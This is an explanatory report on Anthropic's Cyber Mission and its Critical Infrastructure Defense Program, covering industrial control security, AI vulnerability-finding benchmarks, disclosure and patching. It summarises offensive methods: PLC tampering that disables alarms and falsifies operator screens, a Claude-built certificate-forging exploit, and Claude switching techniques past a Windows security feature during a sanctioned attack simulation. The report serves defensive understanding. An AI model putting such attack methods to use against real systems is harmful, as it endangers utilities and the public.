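# Anthropic's Cyber Mission and its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program (October 2026)

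## Industrial systems, software flaws and the AI models that find them

The Cyber Mission is a security effort that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, launched on October 8, 2026. Anthropic (2026) described it as a "long-term commitment to securing the systems everyone depends on". It began with two parts, the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program (CIDP) and OSS Scanner. Through the CIDP, Anthropic supplies Claude models, on-site engineers and threat research to companies that protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) lists 11 founding partners, including the controller maker Rockwell Automation and the security firm CrowdStrike. OSS Scanner is a free service that uses Claude to look for flaws in open-source software and sends the reports to the projects without human review.

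### Operational technology

The industrial half of the effort concerns operational technology (OT). *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the handbook of the US standards institute NIST, defines OT as programmable systems and devices that "interact with the physical environment" or manage devices that do.

In a water plant, for example, a sensor measures the chlorine level in the water. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer near the pipework, compares the reading with a target and speeds up or slows down the chlorine pump. Controllers often also hold alarm and shutdown logic, which alerts the staff or stops the pump if a value leaves the safe range. The staff monitor the process on a screen and may have no reason to open the controller's program for years.

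Attackers have targeted this kind of equipment. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory written with six other US agencies, describes a group that has disrupted PLCs at American water, energy and local-government sites since at least March 2026. The group connected to the controllers over the internet with the manufacturers' own programming software, then copied and altered the programs. Some of the changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so a system could enter an unsafe state without alerting staff. The group also falsified the data on operators' screens. At one site, it left the ordinary logic running and added instructions that overrode those keeping the process within safe limits.

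The advisory describes misconfigured controllers exposed to the internet, not subtle software flaws. The agencies recommend disconnecting the controllers from the internet and, on Rockwell devices, turning the physical switch to "run". A model that finds flaws in code does little against this kind of exposure, but one that helps an engineer check configurations might be useful.

Office IT mostly holds information, and the usual fear is that someone will steal or scramble it. An office laptop can restart for an update over lunch, but a restart in OT may stop a pump. In Industrial Cyber's *NIST SP 800-82 guidance recognizes importance of bringing about cybersecurity*, Julia O'Toole, founder of the security company MyCena, said that an OT security program "needs to put availability, safety, and environmental considerations first". These priorities are a large part of why operators, the utilities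 and plants that run the equipment, are slow to install fixes.

### From a flaw to a fix on a real machine

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or equipment that an attacker could use, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) collected 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. The median patch changed seven lines in one file, while the median codebase had about 387,000 lines. The hard parts are finding which lines to change and getting the new version onto the machines that need it.

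A flaw in wolfSSL that became public in April 2026 went through most of the stages. wolfSSL is an encryption library, which is ready-made code that other programs include. When one device connects to another, it checks a certificate, a digital document used to confirm the other side's identity. Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's strongest line of models for security work, found a weakness in that check. Anthropic reported that the model also built an exploit, a working attack, that someone could use to forge certificates and host a fake bank website that looked entirely genuine to a visitor.

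A working attack, or any input that reliably triggers the flaw, serves as a proof of concept, showing that the flaw exists. Someone then triages the finding by checking whether it is real, how serious it is and whether it is already known. Anthropic relies on outside security firms to triage the flaws its models find in open-source code, starting with critical and high-severity cases. Findings that pass triage go privately to the maintainers, the people responsible for a project, who decide what to fix. Under this practice, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder withholds the details from the public until a patch exists or a deadline passes. Wang and colleagues, who call 90 days the standard window, did the same with the new flaws found in their experiments.

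The wolfSSL flaw became public on April 9, 2026, when the library's developer published an advisory. It was listed the same day as CVE-2026-5194 in NIST's vulnerability database (NIST, 2026). A CVE is a public identifier for a known vulnerability, which lets manufacturers, scanning tools and plant engineers refer to the same flaw. Four days later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security listed the flaw as critical in its *wolfSSL security advisory (AV26-344)* (2026), with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and urged users to update. The flaw affected every version from 3.12.0 up to, but not including, 5.9.1.

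Version 5.9.1 fixed the library, but the devices that contain it still need updating. Each manufacturer has to build the new version into its own firmware, the software that ships inside a device, and then somebody has to install that firmware. BeyondMachines, a security site, warned that older or unsupported devices may never get the fix, which leaves their owners to rely on network isolation and monitoring. Counts of fixed flaws can easily obscure whether devices have been updated. In Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, for instance, "patched upstream" means that a patch has landed since the report went out, whether or not anyone has installed it.

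Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who can compare the code before and after, find the flaw, and attack machines that have not been updated. Wang and colleagues note that attackers do this routinely. An operator who updates slowly may therefore be at greater risk for a while after the patch comes out than before, when perhaps no attacker knew of the flaw.

### Shared code

wolfSSL is open-source software, meaning that anyone may read the code, use it and change it. Manufacturers build on such code because it saves them writing their own, and they do so heavily: according to Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense*, most software supply chains are mostly open source. Hackread's *wolfSSL Vulnerability Hits IoT, Routers and Military Systems, Update to 5.9.1 Now* put the number of devices and apps that use wolfSSL at about 5 billion. BeyondMachines counts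 industrial control systems, routers and cars among its uses. A flaw in a shared library can sit in every product that includes an affected version, whether or not anyone at the manufacturer remembers that the library is there.

Much of this code has few maintainers. Anthropic's researchers had chosen open-source projects that underpin enterprise systems and critical infrastructure for an earlier search for flaws, and VentureBeat reported that many of them are maintained by small teams of volunteers rather than security professionals. Most open-source projects have no service-level agreement, so a manufacturer that depends on such a project cannot demand a fix by a deadline. This code also connects the two parts of the Cyber Mission, because scanning a library could in principle remove a flaw from a controller that nobody at the plant has examined, provided the fix reaches the machine through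 the manufacturer.

### How fast models have improved at finding flaws

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues built from 1,507 vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Anthropic describes these figures as the share of vulnerabilities that the models found, but CyberGym scores normally refer to the benchmark's main task, which is easier than "found" suggests.

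In the main task, an agent (a model that can run commands and try things repeatedly) receives the code from before the patch and a description of the flaw. The description is typically about two dozen words long and can cover the flaw's type, cause and approximate location. The agent must then produce an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the patched one. Automatic checks called sanitizers, compiled into the program, detect the crash, so nobody has to judge the answer. The score is the percentage of flaws the agent reproduces.

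Reproducing a known flaw from a description is still hard. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which human experts took roughly five hours to do it from a public report. In their own 2025 tests, Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the full set, reproducing 17.9% of the flaws, and OpenAI's GPT-5 reproduced 22.0% of a sample of 300 when it reasoned at length. But the agents were given a description of each flaw, which indicated that there was something to find and roughly where. An agent running the older GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the flaws with the description and 3.5% without it.

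The benchmark is also narrow. It covers memory-safety flaws in C and C++ programs, such as when a program reads or writes beyond the memory set aside for it. Wang and colleagues cite industry reports that attribute more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities to these flaws. But the wolfSSL flaw is of a different kind. NIST's database classifies it as improper certificate validation, and a sanitizer probably would not have detected it. A high score is also weak evidence that a model can find flaws in a PLC's control logic, which engineers write in quite different languages.

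Discoveries of previously unreported flaws are better evidence on this point, though messier. Wang and colleagues ran agents on 431 open-source projects without hints and confirmed 7 new vulnerabilities from GPT-4.1 and 22 from GPT-5, with 4 in common. GPT-5 also did better on the CyberGym benchmark, which they took as a sign that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for real-world ability, but two models are weak evidence for that. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting. Nolan's *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026) reported that by April Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. These totals come from different searches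 with different budgets and standards of confirmation, so they can't be used to measure the rate of improvement, though it is hard to dispute that the models are improving.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the whole sequence of finding, proving and patching a flaw, using 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects. The agents were good at writing patches but remained weak at finding and proving flaws. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview, where finding flaws had become the easy part and people's limited capacity to triage, report and patch them held up the work.

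Both can be true because a patch in the benchmark only has to stop the attack and leave the program able to pass its developers' tests. It can succeed without a maintainer reading it and taking responsibility for it, a manufacturer shipping it, or a plant scheduling an outage. A company that scans thousands of files with its strongest model can also miss many flaws and still find more than people can check, whereas every miss lowers an agent's benchmark score.

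### Dual use

Security researchers call a capability dual use when it serves both attack and defense. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) applies the term to cybersecurity as a whole, because the skills that let a security team find and fix a vulnerability can also help a malicious actor exploit it. A proof of concept that convinces a maintainer a flaw is real also gives an attacker a starting point, and the wolfSSL exploit would have worked equally well for an attacker.

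An experiment in summer 2025 extended this to OT. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, had Claude imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Defenders run such imitations to find blind spots, then repeat them after making changes. The laboratory estimated that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks. When one of the tools the researchers supplied failed to get past a Windows security feature, Claude switched to another known technique that worked. The researchers had prepared much of the tooling, so the experiment did not show a model attacking a plant unaided. But the model was Claude Sonnet 4, which scored only 17.9% on CyberGym.

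AI vendors restrict who can use these skills. Anthropic's generally available models block most cyber work, but vetted security professionals can apply for access with fewer blocks, and a selected group of organizations received Claude Mythos through an earlier program, Project Glasswing. Johnson (2026) notes in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* that OpenAI also directs its technology to businesses and governments for defense. Anthropic's blocks sometimes stop programmers who only want to write secure code, a problem the company says it is still working to reduce. An engineer at a small utility who lacks vetted access also faces the same blocks as an attacker.

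The restrictions also apply only to the models of the company that imposes them. When it expanded Project Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that cheap, fast models with powerful cyber capabilities were "around the corner", and by the week of the October launch Sabin described hackers as gaining access to capabilities similar to those of the leading developers' models. The restrictions therefore give defenders a head start of uncertain length, and a plant benefits only if the patch reaches its controllers before attackers gain similar capabilities.

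## What the Cyber Mission commits Anthropic to

Anthropic's October 8 announcement combined services that were available immediately with plans that had no date. Checking whether a free scanner exists is much easier than judging whether a company has fallen short of a general commitment to secure the systems everyone depends on.

### What began on October 8

Anthropic divided the Mission into two areas, critical infrastructure and open-source software, and each is broader than its first program. The infrastructure area also includes protecting government systems, which the CIDP does not cover. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic signs CrowdStrike, Hitachi and 9 more to defend power and water* that Anthropic had already started a similar program for US state, local, tribal and territorial governments in June, and has since given models and technical support to more than half of the states.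 That figure does not distinguish brief consultations from months of work. Johnson reports that Anthropic's help to states and large operators has included scanning and patching code, responding to incidents, and red teaming, in which a friendly team attacks a system to test it.

Anthropic promised inputs to the CIDP, namely models, engineers and threat research. The launch reports by Sabin and Johnson give no figures for engineers, plants or repaired systems. Anthropic described its first step as working with "a small cohort of providers" to learn which strategies are the most effective and practical, so the program is closer to a trial than to a finished service. Constantin reports that Hitachi, one of the partners, will also contribute by joining the program's working groups and sharing its knowledge of industrial equipment.

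The open-source area covers finding vulnerabilities, proposing patches and hardening the underlying code. OSS Scanner does the first two. Hardening usually means changing a program so that a whole class of attack stops working, including attacks that rely on flaws nobody has found yet. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the Defender Advantage Fund, which Anthropic had already set up in August. The fund offers $35 million in usage credits, which are prepaid use of Claude, and one of its three grant areas is this kind of hardening.

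The scanner is the most concrete promise in the Mission. Projects that join get free scans from Anthropic's strongest models, and maintainers can easily tell whether the reports arrive. But Anthropic kept a good deal of discretion over which projects it accepts and how often it scans them. According to the service's page, *OSS Scanner*, the company judges applications case by case and may change the criteria over time. The promised "thorough, periodic" scans could be weekly or yearly.

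### Promises without a date

Anthropic also said it would expand the Mission to release tools, research and resources "in new areas", but it did not name the areas or give a date. On December 4, Anthropic's security news list, *Security*, showed only one item newer than the launch, a joint statement on moving to post-quantum cryptography (encryption meant to withstand quantum computers). This is weak evidence of inactivity, because eight weeks is a short time and the list omits some relevant work, including the scanner's launch post.

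Johnson describes the long-term goal as automating most triage and patching, and developing new security architectures and coding standards. A security architecture is the way a system's parts fit together, which affects how far an intruder who breaks into one part can get into the others. Coding standards are rules for writing programs, and good ones can prevent some flaws.

Johnson gives this goal directly after describing the scanner, and it fits open-source software better than a power plant. A model could check a finding in a library, write a patch and run the project's tests with little help, though a maintainer may still want to read the result. At a plant, someone also has to decide when a pump can be stopped for the patch. The word "most" is also vague, because a model could automate 60% of triage by handling only the easy cases, leaving people with the difficult ones, which probably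 take longer.

The long-term goal continues work that Anthropic had already planned and partly funded, which makes the goal more credible. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the April announcement of its earlier program, listed topics on which the company and leading security organizations might write recommendations, including scaling and automating triage, automating patching, and "secure-by-design" practices (building security in from the beginning). In August, the Defender Advantage Fund offered credits for automating scanning and patching in ways that other projects could copy. However, none of these steps gives a date by which the automation should work.

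### Anthropic's reasons

As part of its case, Anthropic wrote that state-sponsored groups have spent years gaining footholds in these systems so that they can disrupt them. A foothold is access that an intruder keeps for later use, such as a stolen password or a hidden account. Finding and patching flaws helps keep new intruders out but does little about one who is already inside. To deal with that intruder, a plant needs people who can recognize the intruder's methods and search the network for traces. The threat research and the security firms in the CIDP may therefore matter more for this problem than the model's skill with code.

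Anthropic also acknowledged that attackers can misuse frontier models, the most capable ones available. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic (2026) said that over the previous six months it had disrupted cyber operations in which suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals used Claude. The company is therefore offering protection against a danger to which its own models contribute, which is a reason for it to help and for others to want clear commitments from it.

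Another reason is a shortage of resources. Anthropic wrote that infrastructure defenders and the open-source community have decades of experience but face "severe resource shortages" that the present moment has made worse. On-site engineers address a lack of staff fairly directly. The scanner does so less obviously, because every report it sends gives a maintainer more to check. Anthropic says on the service's page that many projects already receive more reports than they can handle, and that it built the scanner for those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The scanner is therefore least suitable for the projects with the least time, though Antipov (2026) notes in *Anthropic запускает защиту электростанций и бесплатную проверку критического открытого кода* that those projects can still rely on Anthropic's older procedure, in which people check each finding first.

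Anthropic wrote that Project Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities, "but we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Antipov reports that the company acknowledged in the announcement that finding a flaw is easier than verifying it, agreeing on a fix and installing the update safely. An earlier Anthropic update on Glasswing had described the same bottleneck.

The two new programs address that bottleneck in different ways. The CIDP adds people and works through companies that already look after industrial equipment, which could help with the late stages, including installation. OSS Scanner removes a delay on Anthropic's side. According to Anthropic's launch post for the scanner, the company had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months and manually reviewed only about 6,000. Sending findings without review gets them to maintainers sooner, but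 the maintainers have to check them. Johnson reports that some organizations had asked for everything the model had found in their software, including unreviewed findings.

Anthropic acknowledged that critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix." For example, someone at the plant has to disconnect the exposed controllers in the FBI's advisory. Anthropic said only that it believed models could help find and repair weaknesses before someone exploited them to cut off power or make water unsafe. Admitting these limits makes the Mission more believable, but it also makes failure harder to identify, since Anthropic could attribute a disappointing result to the problems it had said AI could not solve.

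### What Anthropic left unspecified

Anthropic's outline of the Mission does not include a budget, an end date, a security target, a named person in charge or a schedule for public reports, and neither do the accounts by Sabin, Johnson and Antipov. Sabin adds that Anthropic did not say who will pay for the partners' use of its models.

The closest thing to a target is a forecast about the scanner. Antipov reports that Anthropic expects more than 90% of the scanner's findings to be correct, but points out that this accuracy has not been demonstrated. The forecast covers only the accuracy of the reports, so it could hold even if projects fixed none of the problems reported.

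Anthropic was more specific about its earlier efforts, at least about money:

| | Project Glasswing (April) | Defender Advantage Fund (August) | Cyber Mission (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations | $35 million in usage credits | No total reported |
| Duration | "Many months" | No end date | "Long-term" |
| Public reporting | A report within 90 days | Details of the first recipients "in the coming weeks" | No schedule reported |
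| Security target | None | None | None |

Anthropic said Glasswing participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview after the credits ran out (a token is a short piece of text). It also promised a report on what it had learned and whatever fixes and improvements it could disclose. The report was due in early July, so outsiders knew when to ask for it.

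The figures may be missing for good reasons. The Mission covers several programs, and the cost of the scanner depends on how many projects enroll and how much code they have. A company that is still learning which strategies work at power plants would also have trouble choosing a sensible target. But Anthropic named a sum in August despite its uncertainty, when it said it was starting with a few pilot grants "to learn what works and scales best". It could also have announced a first-year budget for the Mission, or promised to publish what the first group of partners learns.

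None of the three efforts had a security target, so the Mission is not unusual in lacking one. Such a target is hard to set because nobody can count the attacks that did not happen, but it is possible to count repairs. Anthropic could, for example, aim for a certain share of confirmed serious flaws to have a patch within 90 days, or for a certain number of plants to install the fixes by the end of 2027. Without some such measure, a reader cannot tell what would count as the "sufficient reduction" in risk that Glasswing failed to achieve.

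### What readers can hold the company to

Anthropic would plainly break its word if it charged enrolled projects for OSS Scanner or stopped scanning them while still advertising the service. Outsiders would have more trouble verifying that it uses its strongest models, since maintainers see only the reports. The CIDP's 11 founding partners would know if Anthropic sent them no engineers, though they might not want to complain publicly.

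The promise to expand into new areas is too loose to check in this way. A single new tool would fulfil it, and without a deadline Anthropic can always say that the tool is still to come. The long-term goal of automating most triage and patching is even harder to check, because Anthropic could work on it sincerely for ten years and not reach it. Readers can fairly ask for signs of progress, such as fewer findings waiting for human review, but they cannot call the company late when it has set no deadline.

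A news announcement is also not a contract. Any legally enforceable duties are more likely to be in Anthropic's agreements with its partners and in the scanner's terms of use. Those terms are unlikely to give much protection to maintainers who rely on the scanner in their own projects. In introducing the service, Constantin reports that Anthropic caps its liability, the amount it has to pay if the service causes harm, at $1,000, which is small compared with the cost of a serious outage.

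The word "long-term" deserves some caution because Anthropic's security programs have changed quickly. In April the company called Glasswing the start of "a longer-term effort". On October 6, two days before launching the Mission, it said that Glasswing's members would move into a tier of its expanded Cyber Verification Program, which vets security professionals. The members keep their access to advanced models, so this was a reorganization, but anyone tracking a promise made under one program may have to look for the result under another.

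In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and public organizations might, in the medium term, be the ideal home for large security projects of this kind. Such a body could set targets and publish results without a commercial interest in Claude. Sabin, Johnson and Antipov mention no plan to put the Cyber Mission under such a body, which leaves Anthropic to decide what the Mission includes and when to report on it.

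## How the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program is meant to work

Under the CIDP, Anthropic reaches power plants and water utilities through other companies. Sabin reports that these partners will use Anthropic's models, engineers and threat research to find and fix vulnerabilities in their customers' systems. The customers, who operate the plants and utilities, make the final decision on any change because they run the equipment and are accountable if service fails.

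### Why Anthropic works through other companies

Constantin reports that Anthropic described the partners as the consultancies, security companies and equipment makers that operators already rely on. These companies have contracts with the operators, permission to enter their sites and staff who know the machines. Anthropic would probably need years to build the same relationships. An equipment maker also has the source code of its own products and can send a fix it writes for one customer to every plant that uses the product.

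Partners can also supply equipment for realistic tests. In the 2025 experiment with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, Anthropic provided the model, and the laboratory provided the expertise and a physical simulation of a water treatment plant. Anthropic wrote that "neither party could have done this kind of experimentation without the other". The same reasoning applies to the CIDP, although its partners are companies that have products or services to sell to the operators.

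Specialist knowledge also matters, because a model trained mostly on ordinary software may fail to identify which of two similar bugs could stop a turbine. Dragos, an industrial security firm and one of the partners, notes that developers have used IT systems to build and test most AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. Software that protects industrial networks stays in service much longer than IT software, and its flaws carry different risks.

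The program also responds to a complaint from the operational technology industry. Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reports that industry representatives spent part of the spring pressing for access to Mythos Preview, arguing that Project Glasswing had begun with big technology and finance firms and left out a part of infrastructure that hackers often target. Dragos and Hitachi later joined Glasswing, so some of the industry had access to these models before the CIDP, but the CIDP is Anthropic's first program designed around industrial equipment.

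Because the program works through partners, an operator that buys from none of them may get no direct help. A small water utility with one part-time technician could easily be in this position. It might still benefit if a manufacturer such as Rockwell fixed a flaw in a controller it uses, but nobody would help it install the fix.

Anthropic says it is starting with a small cohort to learn which strategies work best. This is sensible, since a bad method does less harm at ten plants than at a thousand. The partners also do different jobs, so Anthropic can compare, for example, an equipment maker scanning its own code with a consultancy reviewing a customer's network. The comparison will be informative only if the partners record similar things, such as how many findings were real and how long each repair took. Partners that sell security services also have a reason to make their own results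 look good.

### What each input could do

Besides reading code, Claude can help with threat modeling, which means working out what an attacker would want from a system, how they could get in and what would stop them. Hitachi (2026) reported that Mythos Preview cut this work from several weeks to a few hours on code bases of millions of lines. The company tried the model on more than 100 use cases and found potentially severe flaws that its existing tools had missed. The model also wrote test code for its findings, which let Hitachi check them during the scan and saved its developers much of the work of weeding out false alarms.

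These results are encouraging, but they come from a press release by Hitachi, which has a strategic partnership with Anthropic. The company did not say how many flaws it confirmed or fixed, or how many reports were false alarms. Hitachi was also examining its own software and had the source code and developers at hand, while a security firm examining a customer's plant often has neither.

Partners need vetted access for this work because Anthropic's public models block most of it. The expanded Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, all of which include Anthropic's most capable models, among them Claude Mythos 5.1. Sabin and Johnson do not report which models or tier the CIDP's partners receive.

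Some operators may come across Claude inside a product they already use. RYT9's *Hitachi จับมือ Anthropic ยกระดับความปลอดภัยทางไซเบอร์ รับมือความเสี่ยงจาก AI*, a Thai news report on Hitachi's statement, describes the program as combining Claude models with products and services in the sectors it covers. For example, a monitoring system could use Claude to explain an alarm to the technician on duty.

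The on-site engineers could help partners build the software around the model. At the national laboratory, researchers wrote a "scaffold", a set of ready-made tools that let Claude act on a computer network. It also turned plain-language requests into chains of attack steps. Hitachi built a similar framework that laid out how its security experts reason through a problem. Both results depended on this preparation, and a partner without it would probably do worse with the same model. Anthropic's engineers have presumably done such work many times, and they can also tell their colleagues where the model fails on industrial code. They may work at partners' offices more often than at plants, since Sabin describes them as going to the companies that secure infrastructure.

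Threat research covers who is attacking, what they want and which methods they use. A partner could use it to decide which of fifty flaws to fix first, or to search a customer's network for signs of a particular group. The partner could also rehearse an attack, as the laboratory's researchers did. For example, it could try the method in the FBI's advisory on test equipment, altering a controller's program and falsifying what the screen shows to see whether anyone notices.

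Anthropic can see how attackers misuse Claude, but not what they do with other companies' models or with models they run on their own computers. Dragos has responded to industrial incidents for over a decade, so it may teach Anthropic more about industrial intruders than it learns in return.

The working groups that Hitachi is joining are probably meant for this exchange, though Constantin does not say what they will discuss or produce. Likely subjects include what Hitachi said it learned from its work under Glasswing: how to evaluate AI-generated findings, how to divide work between models and experts, and what to consider before using the models on infrastructure software. If the groups turned these lessons into a shared procedure, the next partner could build on it.

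### An illustration: one flaw at a water utility

The following case and its numbers are invented. A utility's control server collects readings from the PLCs, shows them on the staff's screens and sends commands back. The server's software has a maintenance function that can change the target chlorine level. The function doesn't check who is using it, so anyone who gets onto the plant's network could change the level.

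The utility hires a security firm in the CIDP and gives it permission to run a scan. The firm also needs the server's source code, which belongs to the equipment maker. If the maker refuses to share it, the firm can examine the compiled program (the version that runs on the machine), which is harder to read. The utility may also forbid the firm from sending details of the utility's network to an outside AI service. Either obstacle could end the work before Claude reads any code.

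**Scanning.** The firm's analyst runs Claude on the code and gets 40 candidate findings, including the maintenance function. Claude could have missed it. In a test by the security company Echo, three models scanned the same three open-source projects, and only one of 121 potential issues was found by all three. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that 100 of the issues were each found by just one model. A partner that relies on Claude alone should therefore not treat a clean scan as proof that the code is safe.

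**Triage.** The analyst now checks the 40 findings. Echo's three models had first produced 446, and the 121 were those left after repeats, false positives, documented behavior and flaws that an attacker could not reach were removed. In this case, Claude writes a short program that sends the maintenance command, and the analyst runs it against a copy of the server connected to a spare controller. The chlorine target changes, which confirms the flaw. The utility's engineer then judges how serious it is, since the controller at the plant may reject any target above a safe limit. If the firm has no copy to test on, the finding may stay unconfirmed, because nobody should try the attack on a working pump.

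The firm reports the flaw privately to the equipment maker, which has to reproduce it and accept that it needs fixing. The maker may disagree, or may have stopped supporting that version years ago. Meanwhile, the utility can switch off the maintenance function or limit which computers can reach the server. On an unsupported system, these measures may be the only fix.

**Writing the patch.** Claude proposes a patch that adds a password check, and the maker's engineers review it. They find that an older type of message still reaches the function without a password, and that the new check would lock out the backup server, which uses the function to take over when the main server fails. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, describes similar mistakes in patches that Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 wrote for six serious vulnerabilities.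 The models often closed only some of the vulnerable paths, or added fragile checks that passed the tests without fixing the underlying flaw. Sometimes they also changed how the program behaved.

Mierczuk and colleagues counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and caused no unwanted changes in behavior. Both models had low success rates by this standard, which is stricter than passing a project's tests. That difference helps explain why agents looked good at patching in CyberGym-E2E. The six flaws were deliberately complex and the models are no longer the newest, so a current model might do better on a simple missing check. But an operator needs the stricter standard, because a patch meant to prevent an outage could cause one if it breaks the backup server.

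The maker releases a corrected version. The utility tries it on a test system, if it has one, and installs it at a time when staff can run the pump by hand. It keeps the old version ready in case the new one fails. The utility's manager can still decide to wait for the next planned shutdown, perhaps months away, and rely on the blocked network connection until then.

**Confirming the fix.** Once the new version is running, the utility's engineer checks that it is exactly the version the maker tested and that readings and alarms behave normally. The analyst repeats the original attack on the test copy, where it should now fail. The utility is then safe from this flaw, but every other utility with the same server still has to install the update.

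Claude could shorten the scanning, the triage and the first draft of the patch. It can do much less to speed up the maker's decision to accept the report or the utility's choice of a date to install the patch, and these could take up most of the time. Hiroaki Koiwa, Hitachi's head of cybersecurity for AI and software services, similarly wrote that people remain essential for final assessments and decisions about risk.

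### Who pays and who tests

When the program launched, Sabin reported that Anthropic had not specified whether partners would get free access to the models or who would pay the computing costs. Johnson describes Anthropic's and OpenAI's defensive programs in general as free, but he does not say this about the CIDP specifically.

Running the model could be expensive. Suppose a control system has three million lines of code, with about ten tokens per line. At the $25 per million input tokens that Anthropic set for Mythos Preview in April, reading the code once would cost about $750. An agent that explores, tests and rereads might process a hundred times as many tokens, which would cost $75,000, excluding charges for output. Newer prices and discounts may change the figure substantially, but a partner would be unlikely to absorb such a cost for every small customer.

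Anthropic had given more detail about funding for its June program for state and local governments. StateScoop reported that smaller governments could apply for up to $100,000 each in usage credits, with weekly training and support from Anthropic's technical staff. Places might also open for large local bodies, including special districts that support water, power or transit. A publicly owned utility may therefore be able to get subsidized help through the June program that a private one could not.

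If Anthropic pays for the CIDP's computing, partners can afford to scan systems that bring in little revenue. If partners pay, they will probably pass the cost on to customers and favor those with larger budgets. Even with free access to Claude, the service would not be free, because the partner's own analysts also charge for their time.

Sabin also found it unclear how partners would test and install fixes without disrupting utilities. Equipment makers can test patches on their own hardware, and the simulated water plant in the 2025 experiment is part of a set of test platforms that the national laboratory runs for the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. Nozomi Networks, another partner, says it will help operators use AI "safely and effectively". But Sabin and Johnson do not describe a common test procedure for the program or say who would bear the loss if a fix stopped a pump.

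### Progress since the launch

Anthropic said in October that several partners were already using Claude to fix vulnerabilities and to help customers do the same, but the launch reports don't identify any plants or give a number of repairs. News coverage of the CIDP seems to have ended on October 9, and no new members, results, changes to the program or answers to the questions about cost and testing appear to have become public by early December. A single patch can wait months for a shutdown, and utilities rarely want to publicize flaws in their systems, so the program may be making progress out of public view or may have barely started.

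## Why industrial systems are hard to repair, and what AI has done there so far

A utility may leave a known flaw in its control system unfixed for years, sometimes for good reasons. The obstacles include the long wait for a planned shutdown, the age of the equipment, the manufacturer's support terms and the cost of testing. A model that writes patches faster does little about most of them.

### Why known flaws stay open

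Industrial equipment lasts much longer than office computers. Stouffer and colleagues give a typical lifetime of three to five years for IT components and 10 to 15 years, sometimes more, for operational technology (OT). A controller installed in 2013 may still be running after its manufacturer has stopped writing patches for it, and the Windows computer that programs it may be out of support too. Old devices often lack encryption or even password protection, and they may not have the memory or processing power to support these features.

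Even when a patch exists, a plant may have to wait to install it. Many industrial processes run around the clock, and owners have to schedule outages days or weeks in advance. A plant with a duplicate controller can update one while the other runs the process, but not every plant has a duplicate. Some equipment is at remote, unstaffed sites, so a technician may have to drive for hours to update a single pumping station.

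Both the manufacturer and the plant should test an update thoroughly before anyone installs it. The plant may then have to revalidate the system, showing again that it meets its requirements. Even routine maintenance can turn on features that the staff had turned off, so Stouffer and colleagues advise checking a device's settings after every patch. Sabin found that the CIDP doesn't explain the testing step.

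The manufacturer's contract can rule out a repair that would otherwise work. Sometimes only one company supports a system, and its terms may forbid security software from anyone else. A plant that installs an unapproved tool can lose its support. It would presumably run the same risk by installing a patch that Claude wrote for a security firm without the manufacturer's involvement. This is a good reason for the CIDP to include equipment makers.

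Some weaknesses are part of the design, so an ordinary patch can't remove them. Controllers exchange messages in formats called protocols, and many older protocols lack authentication. A controller that uses one carries out any properly formed command without checking who sent it. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* describes guidance from CISA, which interviewed operators in five sectors. Secure versions of the common protocols have existed since the early 2000s, but operators told CISA that upgrading a component to use them can cost as much as the original component.

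The operators also feared that the secure versions would interrupt service. One industry standard requires certain protective messages to arrive within 3 milliseconds, and a slow device might miss that limit if it had to sign each message (attach a code that proves who sent it). Signing also depends on digital certificates, and if one expires before anyone renews it, a device could discard a genuine safety message.

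*Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which CISA wrote with four other departments and agencies, warns that active scanning for flaws or routine attack tests would endanger the operation of many old systems. These systems also tend to keep few logs, which makes an intrusion hard to reconstruct.

Large power companies have engineers to work through all this, but a small water utility may have nobody. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) writes in *Does the WWS eliminate connections between OT assets and the Internet?* (2024) that most water and wastewater systems do not regularly patch or update their control systems. The agency told Axios that in 2025 it had identified vulnerabilities at 277 water systems and worked with the utilities to address them (*Cyberattacks expose U.S. water vulnerabilities*, 2026). It had earlier tried to require basic security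 measures from all water systems, but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. The American Water Works Association asked Congress in August for more support for security investment (AWWA, 2026).

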